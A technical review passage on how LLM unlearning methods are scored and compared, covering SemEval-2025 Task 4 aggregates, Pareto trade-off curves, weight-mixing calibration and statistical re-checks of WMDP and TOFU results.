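Triantafillou and colleagues also list other ways of combining scores for image classifiers. The Average Gap takes the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on several sets of images and averages the differences. It penalizes excessive forgetting, unlike the two-part mean of Dorna and colleagues. But it depends on how well accuracy gaps measure forgetting, and in the competition, methods with similar accuracy gaps on the forget images often had very different forgetting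 scores. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that researchers have discussed the choice of formula too little, and that nobody can say in advance when one is preferable to another.

### SemEval-2025 Task 4

The organisers of a 2025 competition on language models used an arithmetic mean. As Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, explain, entrants had to make models with one and seven billion parameters forget some invented short stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real Wikipedia biographies. The score was

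final score = (task aggregate + privacy score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of twelve numbers. They cover the three kinds of text, each tested by completing a passage and by answering questions, on both the forget set and the retain set. The privacy score is

privacy score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

where AUC measures how well an attacker can separate forgotten texts from texts the model never saw. It is 0.5 for an attacker who is guessing, which gives a privacy score of 1. A model that finds the forgotten texts far too familiar, or far too strange, scores close to 0.

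For the seven-billion-parameter model, the organisers required entries to score above 37.1% on MMLU, which was 75% of the original model's 49.4%. They added this floor because they expected that methods such as gradient ascent could score well on the other parts while ruining the model. The next table shows the top five teams and SHA256, a team the floor disqualified. It includes the harmonic mean and the product, calculated from the same three scores.

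| Team | Task aggregate | Privacy | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 | 0.237 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 | 0.310 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 | 0.021 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 | 0.051 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 | 0.048 |
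| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 | 0 |

Without the floor, SHA256 would have won with a model whose MMLU accuracy was close to chance. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own account, reports an MMLU loss of 46%. The formula weights its three parts equally, but MMLU accuracy can only fall from 49.4% to about 25%, so destroying all of the model's measurable general knowledge lowers the final score by at most 0.08. Moving the privacy score from 0 to 1 raises the final score by 0.33. Compared with AILS-NTUA, SHA256's lower MMLU accuracy lowered its final score by 0.056, while its better task aggregate and privacy score together raised it by 0.061.

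The 37.1% floor on MMLU accuracy allowed a model to lose half of its accuracy above chance, since guessing already gives 25%. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the teams' MMLU scores fell into two groups on either side of the floor, with most above it. They suggest that teams deliberately tuned their methods to stop before crossing it. The top five teams all scored 43.6% or higher.

The organisers set no MMLU floor for the one-billion-parameter model because its accuracy was near chance from the start. The top five teams on this model, with SHA256 in second place, all had MMLU accuracy between 24.2% and 25.0%, so a third of the formula was practically constant.

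AILS-NTUA finishes first among the qualified teams whether the official arithmetic mean, the harmonic mean or the product is used. Second place depends on the formula: it goes to ZJUKLAB under the arithmetic mean, Mr. Snuffleupagus under the harmonic mean, and YNU under the product. Even without any floor, the harmonic mean would have ranked SHA256 behind AILS-NTUA.

The winner's model also showed some damage. On the retain set it scored only 0.493 for completing the stories and 0.556 for completing the real biographies, yet its task aggregate was 0.827. A harmonic mean drops sharply when one value is near zero, but a couple of mediocre values among twelve lower it much less. Ramakrishna and colleagues add that the winning model reportedly produced garbage text in response to certain prompts.

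In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, the runner-up's paper, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged their weights. In their own tests, the merged model had an AUC of 0.501, almost exactly the ideal, and a final score of 0.806, well above the competition winner's 0.706. Its MMLU accuracy was 48.0%, close to the original model's.

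The model answered questions about forgotten people with an endless string of sixes, and gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 common-knowledge questions written in the style of the forget questions, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The damage did not show up in its MMLU score, probably because a multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write an answer.

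When the organisers ran the same system on their unreleased data, the privacy score fell from 0.997 to 0.048, which explains nearly all of the drop in the final score from 0.806 to 0.487. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets caused the fall. The two models they merged had AUCs of 0.022 and 0.818, so the merged model probably reached 0.5 because the two balanced out on the local data, and that balance didn't hold on the unreleased data.

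### When a single score is defensible

There are good reasons to combine forgetting and retention into one score. A competition with more than a thousand teams has to rank them, and an automatic search needs a score to maximize when choosing among dozens of configurations. An announced formula also makes it harder for authors to emphasize whichever metric favors their method. A paper that reports forgetting and retention separately but claims the "best balance" still weighs one against the other, without telling readers the weights.

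Before using a formula, researchers can test it on three models whose order they already know: the untouched model, the retrained model and one wrecked on purpose. The retrained model should come first by a clear margin. Koh and colleagues' product fails because it scores the untouched and retrained models equally. The eight real methods were enough to reveal the problem with Dorna and colleagues' two-part mean. Their three-part mean passes, at least on the models they compared. When the goal is to remove a whole field and no retrained model exists, a model trained on filtered data could be used instead, as in the equivalence tests discussed earlier.

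Researchers also need to fix weights and floors before anyone sees the results, for the same reason as the margin in an equivalence test. Someone who knows the scores can nearly always find reasonable-looking weights that favor a particular method. In the example of models A and B, the arithmetic mean favors A, but giving retention 60% of the weight instead of 50% ties them at 0.70, and any higher weight favors B. A user's needs are a better source of weights. A company that can't accept more than a two-point loss on MMLU should set that as the floor and rank the methods that pass by forgetting alone. The floor should be stated in accuracy above chance and cover written answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

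The scale should not depend on which other methods are in the comparison, which rules out scoring the best method 1 and the worst 0. Even combining the biology and cybersecurity accuracies requires choosing how to average them. Yang and colleagues use the root mean square, which gives 30.4% for a model that scores 25% and 35%, rather than the ordinary average of 30%. That 0.4-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between methods.

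Using a combined score to choose the configuration or checkpoint as well as to report results introduces the selection bias described earlier, whatever the formula. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a comparison of methods for models that handle images as well as text, picks each method's checkpoint by the mean of forget quality and model utility, then reports both measures on the same data. It labels the results as possibly optimistic for this reason and avoids drawing conclusions from small differences. The NeurIPS organisers used a stronger safeguard by keeping the details of their attacks secret and deciding the final ranking on a new division of the data into forget and retain sets.

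Authors should report the component scores beside the aggregate and repeat the ranking with at least one other reasonable formula, which takes no extra computing. For AILS-NTUA, this would have confirmed the result. For SimNPO and GradDiff, it would have shown that the order depends on the formula and that readers need the full trade-off curves to choose between the two methods.

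## What do trade-off curves show that a single result cannot?

Every unlearning method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of steps, the learning rate, the weight on the forget term or, for RMU, the size of c. Stronger unlearning usually lowers both the forget score and the retain score. A method therefore has a range of results, and a table row gives only one. A trade-off curve plots the range, so readers can see how the method performs at strengths its developers didn't report.

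### Building a curve

1. Run the method at several strengths, from one that barely changes the model to one that wrecks it. If the method has several settings, vary them together.
2. Measure the forget score and the retain score of every resulting model.
3. Plot each model as a point, with the forget score on the horizontal axis and the retain score on the vertical axis. Good models lie toward the top left.
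4. Drop every point that another point of the same method beats on both scores. The remaining points form the method's Pareto frontier, which serves as its trade-off curve.

In this invented example, the original model scores 64% on hazardous questions and 60% on general knowledge. Two methods, P and Q, are each run at five strengths.

| Strength | P, forget score | P, retain score | Q, forget score | Q, retain score |
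|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 59% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 43% | 58% | 52% | 56% |
| 3 | 38% | 56% | 41% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 53% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 49% | 26% | 47% |

P's strongest setting drops out because P at strength 4 both forgets more and retains more. All five of Q's points stay. The better method now depends on how much retention the user needs.

| Lowest acceptable retain score | P's best forget score | Q's best forget score |
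|---|---|---|
| 56% | 38% | 52% |
| 53% | 36% | 41% |
| 50% | 36% | 30% |
| 47% | 36% | 26% |

P removes a lot of knowledge with little loss in retain score, but its forget score stops falling at 36%. Q lowers the retain score more at the start, but its forget score keeps falling. If Q's scores change smoothly between strengths 3 and 4, Q becomes the better method once the retain score drops below about 51.6%. A paper that reported only P at strength 3 and Q at strength 5 would give forget scores of 38% and 26% and retain scores of 56% and 47%. Readers could not tell from these that Q would do far worse than P at P's retain score.

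### Reporting at a fixed level of retention

Authors who don't have room for a whole curve can report each method's forget score at one agreed retain score, as Koh and colleagues did on WMDP by tuning every competing method to an MMLU accuracy near 35%. On the plot, these forget scores are where each curve crosses a horizontal line at that retain score. Two or three retain scores are better than one, since a single score can't show whether the methods' ranking changes along the curves.

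Retention also has to match closely. Between strengths 3 and 4, Q's forget score falls by 11 points while its retain score falls by 3. At that rate, a 1.9-point mismatch in retention, the spread in Koh and colleagues' table, would correspond to about 7 points of forgetting.

A looser version sets a limit on damage and ranks the methods that stay within it. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* for GraphSU, a method that extends forgetting to training examples from which the model could reconstruct the unwanted facts. They measure leakage as the share of test prompts, including paraphrased and indirect questions, that still produce something close in meaning to the forgotten answer. They measure damage by perplexity on the retain data and compare only methods whose perplexity stays below 10.

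On TOFU with the small model GPT-2 Medium, GraphSU leaked on 46.83% of prompts and stayed within the cap on retain perplexity. GRU leaked on 38.13% but exceeded the cap, with a retain perplexity of 79.11. GRU would rank ahead of GraphSU on leakage alone, but it ranks behind when the cap is applied.

Excluding that GRU model seems right, since a perplexity of 79 means it predicts the retained text very badly. The exact cap hardly matters for this pair, because any value between GraphSU's perplexity and 79 gives the same ranking. But the cap rejects only one GRU model. A gentler GRU run might have kept perplexity below 10, and its leakage could have been higher or lower than GraphSU's.

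The perplexity limit of 10 can also make methods that pass it easily look better or worse than they are. Khan and colleagues report that DPO, AltPO and SELU kept perplexity low but leaked heavily. Some of them may have been able to forget more before reaching the limit. Plotting each method's curve up to the limit would show whether the limit distorted the comparison. The curves would also show that the best model under the limit still leaked on nearly half of the prompts, though a control with the same loss and no extended forgetting leaked about 46 percentage points more.

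### Equal retention by mixing weights

Tuning every method to the same retain score takes many runs, and small changes in a hyperparameter can make the score jump past the target. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid this by adjusting the model after unlearning. They average its weights with those of the original model:

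mixed weights = (1 − α) × (original weights) + α × (unlearned weights)

At α = 0 this gives the original model, and at α = 1 the unlearned one. They found that both scores change fairly smoothly in between. Their calibration then works as follows:

1. Unlearn with each method as usual.
2. Set a floor for the retain score, as a share τ of the original model's. They used 95% for Phi-1.5, a small language model, and 90% for Llama-2-7B.
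3. Search for the largest α at which the mixed model stays above the floor. A binary search does this: try the middle of the range, then keep the upper half if the model passes and the lower half if it fails.
4. Compare the forget scores of the mixed models.

Both scores measure extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest exactly. Wang and colleagues chose it after testing five metrics against four attacks, including jailbreak prompts and relearning. For each metric, they checked how well scores before an attack correlated with scores after it, across 24 combinations of model, task and method. Extraction strength had the strongest correlation under relearning and under probes that read the model's inner layers.

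The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task. The original model's extraction strength was 0.828 on the retained questions and 0.774 on the forget questions.

| Method | Retain, before mixing | Forget, before mixing | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
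| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |

The KL retain term penalizes changes in the model's probabilities on retained data. Before mixing, NPO has the worst forgetting score of the four methods and the other three have perfect scores, but two of those three models are useless. After mixing restores most of the models' retention, the gradient ascent model has forgotten almost nothing, and NPO is close to the best method.

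### What calibration leaves open

The retain scores are only roughly equal. With τ at 90%, the floor is 0.745, and three of the four mixed models fall below it. One possible cause is that the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, even if the model failed at that value. Gradient ascent was compared at a higher retain score (0.778) than RMU (0.711), which partly explains its poor forget score.

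Wang and colleagues also varied τ and concluded that the ranking of methods stayed the same. Their figures for gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7B don't support this.

| Floor τ | Gradient ascent, retain | Gradient ascent, forget | NPO, retain | NPO, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.346 | 0.122 | 0.538 | 0.189 |
| 60% | 0.473 | 0.158 | 0.644 | 0.281 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.116 |

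Gradient ascent has the lower forget score at the two looser floors, but NPO's is much lower at the 90% floor. Among all six methods tested, gradient ascent drops from third to last. This reversal resembles the swap between P and Q, but the comparison is unfair at the looser floors, where NPO retained much more. NPO's unlearned model already kept 0.499 before mixing, above both floors. Mixing can only pull a model back toward the original, so no value of α could have lowered NPO's retention to gradient ascent's level.

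Another oddity is that NPO's forget score is lowest under the strictest retention floor, although requiring more retention should preserve more of the knowledge targeted for forgetting. Either the mixing path is less smooth than it appeared elsewhere, or these rows come from different unlearning runs.

Calibration also doesn't remove the need to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. On the same task, gradient ascent with the KL term had a calibrated forget score of 0.581 after one epoch and 0.023 after two, and the two-epoch model retained slightly more. For GradDiff, Wang and colleagues recommend a retain weight of 2, which gave 0.339 on the 5% task. A weight of 4 gave 0.090, better than any method in the table above. On the 10% task, the weight of 2 was much better (0.098 against 0.318), so their recommendation is a sensible compromise, but the calibrated score still depends on the settings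 as well as the method. Each mixing path starts from one unlearned model, so a model off that path may forget better at the same retain score.

Relying on extraction strength alone is a further weakness. FUNDIAL's results, discussed earlier, show that this metric can differ widely from a judge's assessment of what the model still knows. Dorna and colleagues avoid ranking methods on any single forget metric. Their GradDiff model had a privacy score near zero, but could have looked like a complete success on extraction strength.

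Wang and colleagues' own results on rephrased questions support the same conclusion. On the original wording, the KL variant and NPO score almost the same, at 0.095 and 0.110. On paraphrases, again after calibration, they score 0.152 and 0.278, compared with 0.413 for the original model. NPO removed only about a third of what the original model could produce when the questions were reworded.

### Areas under the curve

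To compare many methods on many benchmarks, researchers sometimes reduce each curve to the area under it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) did this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* to test whether facts are easier to unlearn when the model learned them from several paraphrases instead of one sentence. They varied the unlearning strength by taking more steps of gradient ascent, or by subtracting a larger multiple of the weight changes that come from overfitting the forget data. Both scores plotted on each curve are the average probability the model gives to the right fact in a wording it hasn't seen.

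Call the forget score u and the retain score r, with starting values u₀ and r₀. They compute two areas:

Norm-AUC = area under the curve of r/r₀ against u/u₀

AUC = area under the curve of r against u, extended by a straight line from (u₀, r₀) to (1, 1)

A Norm-AUC of 0.5 means that the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate. The AUC also depends on how much the model knew at the start. If both scores start at the same value s, converting the normalized curve back to raw scores multiplies its area by s², and the straight line adds (1 − s²)/2. Together these give

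AUC = 0.5 + s² × (Norm-AUC − 0.5)

On the dataset that Wu and colleagues built from TOFU, s was only 0.12 to 0.16, so s² was below 0.03 and the AUC could hardly vary. All twelve AUC values on this dataset are 0.50 or 0.51, while the Norm-AUC ranges from 0.54 to 0.65.

The AUC and Norm-AUC can also rank the same models differently. For Llama-2-7B on a dataset of invented family relations, with gradient ascent on the original training sentences, the Norm-AUC was higher after learning from single sentences than from paraphrases (0.59 against 0.55), but the AUC was lower (0.52 against 0.54). Across 24 settings, the AUC was always higher for paraphrases, while the Norm-AUC was higher for single sentences in five. The models that learned from paraphrases scored higher before unlearning (0.68 against 0.47 in this example), which raises their AUC. Wu and colleagues report both areas, so readers can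 separate the effect of the higher starting score from the effect of unlearning.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, compare methods by the area under their Pareto frontiers, after putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

F = (original forget score − forget score) / (original forget score − target)

U = retain score / original retain score

The target is the retrained model's score where one exists, and otherwise a known value such as the chance level. For MMLU they measure U in points above chance. They cap both F and U at 1, then compute

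area = ∫₀¹ (highest U among the settings with F of at least x) dx

A method that reaches the target without losing any utility scores 1, and one that forgets nothing scores 0. With a target of 25% and retention measured above chance, the invented methods P and Q score 0.67 and 0.77. Q scores higher because the area includes deep forgetting that P never reaches. P is still the better choice for anyone who needs a retain score of 53% or more, because the area averages over every level of forgetting, including levels that a given user would never accept.

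Shkabrii and colleagues used the area to test PINT, a method that trains a model so that its internal representation of forget text carries little information about the next token. PINT's area averaged 0.95 across their benchmarks, and none of six rival methods averaged more than 0.90. The chart that opens their paper shows a different quantity, however. On each benchmark they rescale the areas again:

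rescaled area = (area − worst area) / (best area − worst area)

The best method always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, no matter how far apart they are, as two invented benchmarks show.

| Method | Area, benchmark 1 | Rescaled | Area, benchmark 2 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Worst | 0.93 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The methods are nearly tied on benchmark 1, while the worst method barely works on benchmark 2. After rescaling, the two benchmarks look identical. Shkabrii and colleagues say they rescale to make the differences readable on every benchmark, and they calculate their 0.95 and 0.90 from the unscaled areas. But a reader could badly misjudge PINT's lead from the distances in the chart, especially since PINT is sometimes less than 1% ahead of or behind a rival. As with the rescaled aggregate scores discussed earlier,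 adding one very poor method would move all the others closer to the top.

Results at a fixed level of forgetting are more informative than either area. One benchmark tests whether unlearning removes the trace that random noise left on a model during training. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, and the best other method kept 63%. A method has a separate curve for each forget metric. On MUSE's news articles, every method, including PINT, lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model. When the test was word-for-word reproduction, PINT matched the retrained model with 91% of its utility left, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

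### Luck at every point

A curve drawn through the best test results has selection bias at every point, for the same reason that a single best score does. Step 4 of the construction keeps the points that no other point beats, which favors models that did better by chance on one axis or the other. Adding another setting can push the frontier outward but never inward, so the method with the longer search tends to get the larger area.

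In their noise test, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs, which is fair, but they plotted a checkpoint every 25 steps, so each method had many more than nine chances to score well. On the other benchmarks, they varied only the learning rate for gradient ascent but four or five settings for SimNPO. They built the frontiers from the same benchmark scores that they report.

Random error in the forget score matters more where the original model knew less. A forget score that is two points too low raises F by 0.05 on WMDP-Bio, where Zephyr scores about 39 points above chance before unlearning, and by 0.11 on WMDP-Cyber, where it scores 19 points above. PINT's average lead in area is 0.05. Averaging over several benchmarks makes that lead somewhat more reliable, but a similar lead on WMDP-Cyber alone would be weak evidence of a better method.

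Held-out data removes this bias:

1. Score every configuration on validation questions, for both forgetting and retention.
2. Find the Pareto frontier on those scores.
3. Run only the frontier configurations on the test questions and plot all of them.
4. Draw a confidence interval on each axis.

Some of the plotted points will probably be worse than others on both test scores. Researchers should leave them in, because removing them would mean selecting on the test set. To estimate the uncertainty in the area, they can resample the test questions many times, recompute the area each time and report the range that covers 95% of the results.

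The intervals also limit what we can conclude from a crossing point. At a retain score of 53%, P leads Q by 5 points of forgetting. With as many questions as WMDP-Bio and independent errors, the margin on that lead is about ±3.8 points, so the lead is probably real. It shrinks to zero near the crossing. Given the slope of Q's curve there, uncertainty in the forget scores alone could move the crossing by about one point of retain score in either direction. Variation between unlearning runs adds uncertainty, and Shkabrii and colleagues used the same single seed for every method in their curves.

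### The retain axis and the bill

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as its retain score. On TOFU, Shkabrii and colleagues found that NPO and UNDIAL rose above the original model's utility, because both methods fine-tune on retained answers that are also part of TOFU's utility test. Capping U at 1 removes the excess, but the extra training could still hide damage at other points on the curve.

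Another of their tests shows that a general retain score can miss damage to related knowledge. They taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then made it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT brought accuracy on the occupations close to chance, but accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and stayed at 97% with PINT. A curve with MMLU on the vertical axis might have shown little difference between the two methods.

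Curves also take a lot of computing. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 settings, which used roughly 2,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. For RMU on WMDP-Cyber, one run with Zephyr took 12 minutes to train and 11 to test on two older A100 processors. At that rate, a curve with 20 strengths would take almost eight hours, or about 23 with three unlearning seeds.

Mixing weights needs only one training run per curve, but each of the 20 mixtures still has to be tested, so the time falls only to just under four hours. On TOFU, with a one-billion-parameter model, testing took longer than training for every method the researchers timed, so the total time depends mostly on the number of points on the curve, however those points are produced.

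## Which published conclusions survive once these sources of error are counted?

Most papers publish one accuracy per method, without a curve, a repeated run or an interval. Readers can still check a good deal by arithmetic, because the number of questions is public and they can reasonably guess the size of the search. The accuracies below come from the papers. The intervals, leads and allowances are calculated from those accuracies and don't appear in the papers.

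Some of these errors add uncertainty, and others bias the result. A limited number of questions, a single unlearning seed and a single trained model all make a score less certain but don't make it too high or too low on average, so they require a wider interval. Picking the lowest of many forget scores overstates forgetting, so the estimate itself needs correcting. A poorly run baseline exaggerates the new method's lead. Adding questions or seeds reduces the uncertainty but doesn't fix a weak baseline.

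### RMU on Zephyr-7B

Much later work builds on the main result in the WMDP paper. The allowance for selection in this table is a worst case because it assumes that Li and colleagues chose the best of 90 equally good configurations with independent errors.

| Test | Before | After | Change | 95% interval on the change (computed) | Change after the allowance (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% | 31.2% | −32.5 | −36.2 to −28.8 | −29.3 |
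| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% | 28.2% | −15.8 | −18.7 to −12.9 | −13.3 |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | −1.0 | −2.2 to +0.2 | −2.0 |

The allowance is too large if applied to all three rows, because the search produced one configuration, which can't be expected to get the full benefit of luck on every score. If the team had ranked configurations by the sum of the two forget scores, luck would have contributed about 2.5 points on biology and 1.6 on cybersecurity, instead of 3.2 and 2.5.

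Both drops survive. Even with the full allowance, the lower ends of the intervals leave a fall of about 25 points on biology and 10 on cybersecurity. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the variation between unlearning seeds is unknown, but the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 15 points on biology and 7 on cybersecurity to put the drops in doubt. That is unlikely, because RMU also cut biology accuracy by about 45 points on Yi-34B and 41 on Mixtral-8x7B.

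Li and colleagues also had something close to a held-out test. While writing the benchmark, they removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning. With 122 questions, the margin of error on a drop of this size is about ±12 points, so the private set confirms that a large drop carries over to unseen questions but is too small to reveal three points of selection bias.

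The claim that RMU brings accuracy "near random" is less well supported. The biology score is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, and the cybersecurity score is about three. By the earlier conversion from accuracy to knowledge, these scores correspond to knowing 8% of the biology answers and 4% of the cybersecurity answers. Selection probably makes the reported accuracy lower than the true accuracy, and correcting for this raises the figures to roughly 12% and 8%. Neither score would pass the earlier equivalence test, which allows a margin of 3 percentage points around chance.

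But 25% may be the wrong target, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored far above it. A fairer claim is that RMU removed most of what the questions can detect. In support of this, Li and colleagues used half of the questions to train simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance on the other half. However, when they unlearned the related model Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget text, its accuracy recovered, so the low score doesn't show that the knowledge was gone from the weights.

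The evidence for the retention claims is mixed. A measured fall of one point on MMLU could reflect a true fall of anywhere from zero to two points. If RMU left most answers unchanged, a paired comparison would have a much narrower interval and might well show a small real loss. Yi-34B's fall of 2.0 points is outside the margin of error even without pairing. Li and colleagues also say that RMU retains general biology knowledge, citing the college biology section, where accuracy fell from 68.1% to 63.2%. That section has only 144 questions, and the interval on the change runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 6, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim. The losses in virology and computer security are larger than the margin of error, even though those sections are of similar size.

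RMU's lead over the three older methods also survives, at least against chance errors. On biology it scored 12.6 points lower than SCRUB, the best of them, and on cybersecurity 6.8 points lower than SSD. The hyperparameter searches for SCRUB and SSD may have been poorer, though, and an interval can't account for that.

### UUE against RMU and NPO

Margins are much smaller in papers that try to improve on RMU and NPO. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed mixing weights, present UUE, which inserts a small matrix after some of the model's layers. The matrix changes the activations on forget text, but only along directions that the retain text hardly uses, so it should leave other abilities mostly intact. A second version, UUE-L, uses a smaller matrix. They conclude that both versions reach a lower average WMDP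 accuracy than RMU and NPO while keeping a higher MMLU accuracy.

They tuned their own method by grid search but didn't give the size of the grid. For the baselines, they used the settings from the original papers or code where these existed, and searched only where they didn't. The next table tests the leads on the average of biology and cybersecurity. The question margin for a difference between two such averages is ±2.4 points. To allow for picking, we assume that UUE was the best of 27 equally good configurations, which adds 1.7 points, so a lead must exceed about 4.1 points to hold. The last two rows concern ETW, the uncertainty-weighted method from Koh and colleagues.

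| Comparison | Base model | Lead in forget score | Verdict (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUE over RMU | Phi-1.5 | 4.3 points | Holds, barely |
| UUE over RMU | Zephyr-7B | 0.25 | Within question noise |
| UUE-L over RMU | Phi-1.5 | 3.2 | Holds only without the allowance |
| UUE-L over RMU | Zephyr-7B | 1.2 | Within question noise |
| UUE over NPO | Phi-1.5 | 6.3 | Holds |
| UUE over NPO | Zephyr-7B | 5.8 | Holds |
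| UUE-L over NPO | Phi-1.5 | 5.2 | Holds |
| UUE-L over NPO | Zephyr-7B | 6.7 | Holds |
| ETW over NPO, biology | StableLM Zephyr 3B | 0.9 | Within question noise |
| ETW over NPO, cybersecurity | StableLM Zephyr 3B | 0.3 | Within question noise |

Five of the eight UUE comparisons hold, four of them against NPO. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, UUE-L's lead over RMU on Phi-1.5 would also hold, but the two leads over RMU on Zephyr still would not.

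On Zephyr, UUE scored 3.9 points lower than RMU on biology and 3.3 points higher on cybersecurity, so the two methods nearly tie on average. Each difference is slightly larger than its question margin, so UUE may really be better on one subject and worse on the other.

### Which RMU?

The larger problem is the baseline. Two teams applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and got very different models.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
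|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, from Li and colleagues | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| RMU, from Wang and colleagues | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
| UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% |

The two biology scores for RMU are 9.7 points apart, about five standard errors. UUE has a better balance than the RMU model in the second row but scores worse on all three measures than the one in the first row.

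The MMLU column may not be comparable, because Wang and colleagues describe it as an average that focuses on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues list four such subjects, and their average scores on these are 58.9% for the original Zephyr and 45.8% after RMU, close to Wang and colleagues' 60.8% and 42.4%. If Wang and colleagues measured those four subjects, their RMU baseline kept about as much as it should have, but UUE's 6.3-point lead is based on roughly 500 questions and has a margin of about ±6 points. If they measured the whole of MMLU, the lead is far outside the noise, but their RMU lost 18 points where Li and colleagues' RMU lost one. Either way, the lead is weaker evidence for UUE than it looks.

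The comparison on Yi-34B is more doubtful. Wang and colleagues give six figures for the original model and RMU, and five of them match Li and colleagues' table to the last digit. The sixth, RMU's biology accuracy, is 51.2% in the newer paper and 30.7% in the older one. A copying error would explain the difference, though a new run could in principle have produced it. UUE's biology accuracy is 45.2%, which is 6 points better than RMU's newer figure but 14.5 points worse than the older one. Its leads on cybersecurity (1.6 points) and MMLU (0.4 points) are within the noise.

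The biology and cybersecurity columns for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are probably swapped. They give the original model 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity, but every other original model in these papers does better on biology, and GPT-4 scored only 55.3% on cybersecurity in Li and colleagues' test. A swap doesn't change the average of the two scores, which is 10.3 points lower for UUE than for RMU (27.3% against 37.6%). UUE's lead is larger than any reasonable allowance for error.

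Here too the baseline may be weak. Dang and colleagues used a method closely related to RMU, steering the same model along a random direction, and reached an average of 34.0% while MMLU fell by only 1.1 points, from 63.8% to 62.7%. Wang and colleagues' RMU lost 5.9 points of MMLU and forgot less. Similarly, NPO on Zephyr lost about 17 points of MMLU accuracy in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but roughly 1 to 2.5 in the comparison by Dang and colleagues, who tuned the retain weights. The four leads over NPO that exceed the noise could therefore still come from NPO's settings.

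On TOFU, the p-value again exaggerates a lead. On the 5% task with Phi-1.5, UUE's forget quality, which is a p-value, is 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 70 times that of DPO, the best competing method. Those p-values correspond to gaps from the retrained model of 56 questions in 200 for UUE and 63 in 200 for DPO. The difference of seven questions is well within the margin of error for 200 questions, and both methods clearly fail to match the retrained model.

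### Eight methods with nearly the same score

Koh and colleagues compared ETW with seven other methods on StableLM Zephyr 3B. They say ETW has a better trade-off than NPO because its accuracy is lower on both forget sets. The difference is 11 of 1,273 biology questions and 5 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

Configuration selection matters less in this comparison because each baseline's configuration was chosen by its MMLU accuracy, not its forget score. Question noise is still large enough to make the ranking unreliable. The eight biology scores span 4.2 points and the eight cybersecurity scores span 2.6, while eight equally good methods with independent errors would span about 3.9 and 2.9 points respectively. Only one of ETW's 14 comparisons with its rivals shows a difference outside the margin of error, a 4.2-point lead on biology over SatImp, a method that weights words by the model's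 confidence. One such result in 14 comparisons at the 5% level is unsurprising.

The conclusion that all eight methods work to some extent still holds. They lowered biology accuracy by 12 to 17 points and cybersecurity accuracy by 5 to 7, and each drop exceeds its margin. They also lowered MMLU by about ten points. Koh and colleagues note that the cybersecurity scores hardly vary and that another method, SCE, did better on cybersecurity.

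### When the claim is that nothing changed

Dang and colleagues claim that steering forget text along a meaningful direction forgets about as well as steering it along a random one, as RMU does, and also changes the model's behavior in a predictable way. A small test makes it easier to support the claim that the two forget about equally well, just as it does for claims that a model is at chance.

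The Zephyr table compares ten meaningful directions, each with its own random control. The margin of error on a difference between two forget scores is about ±2.2 points. Nine of the ten directions differ from their controls by no more than that. The exception is truthfulness, at 28.2% against 25.6% for its control. The data therefore rule out large differences in forgetting but are too imprecise to detect a difference of a point or two.

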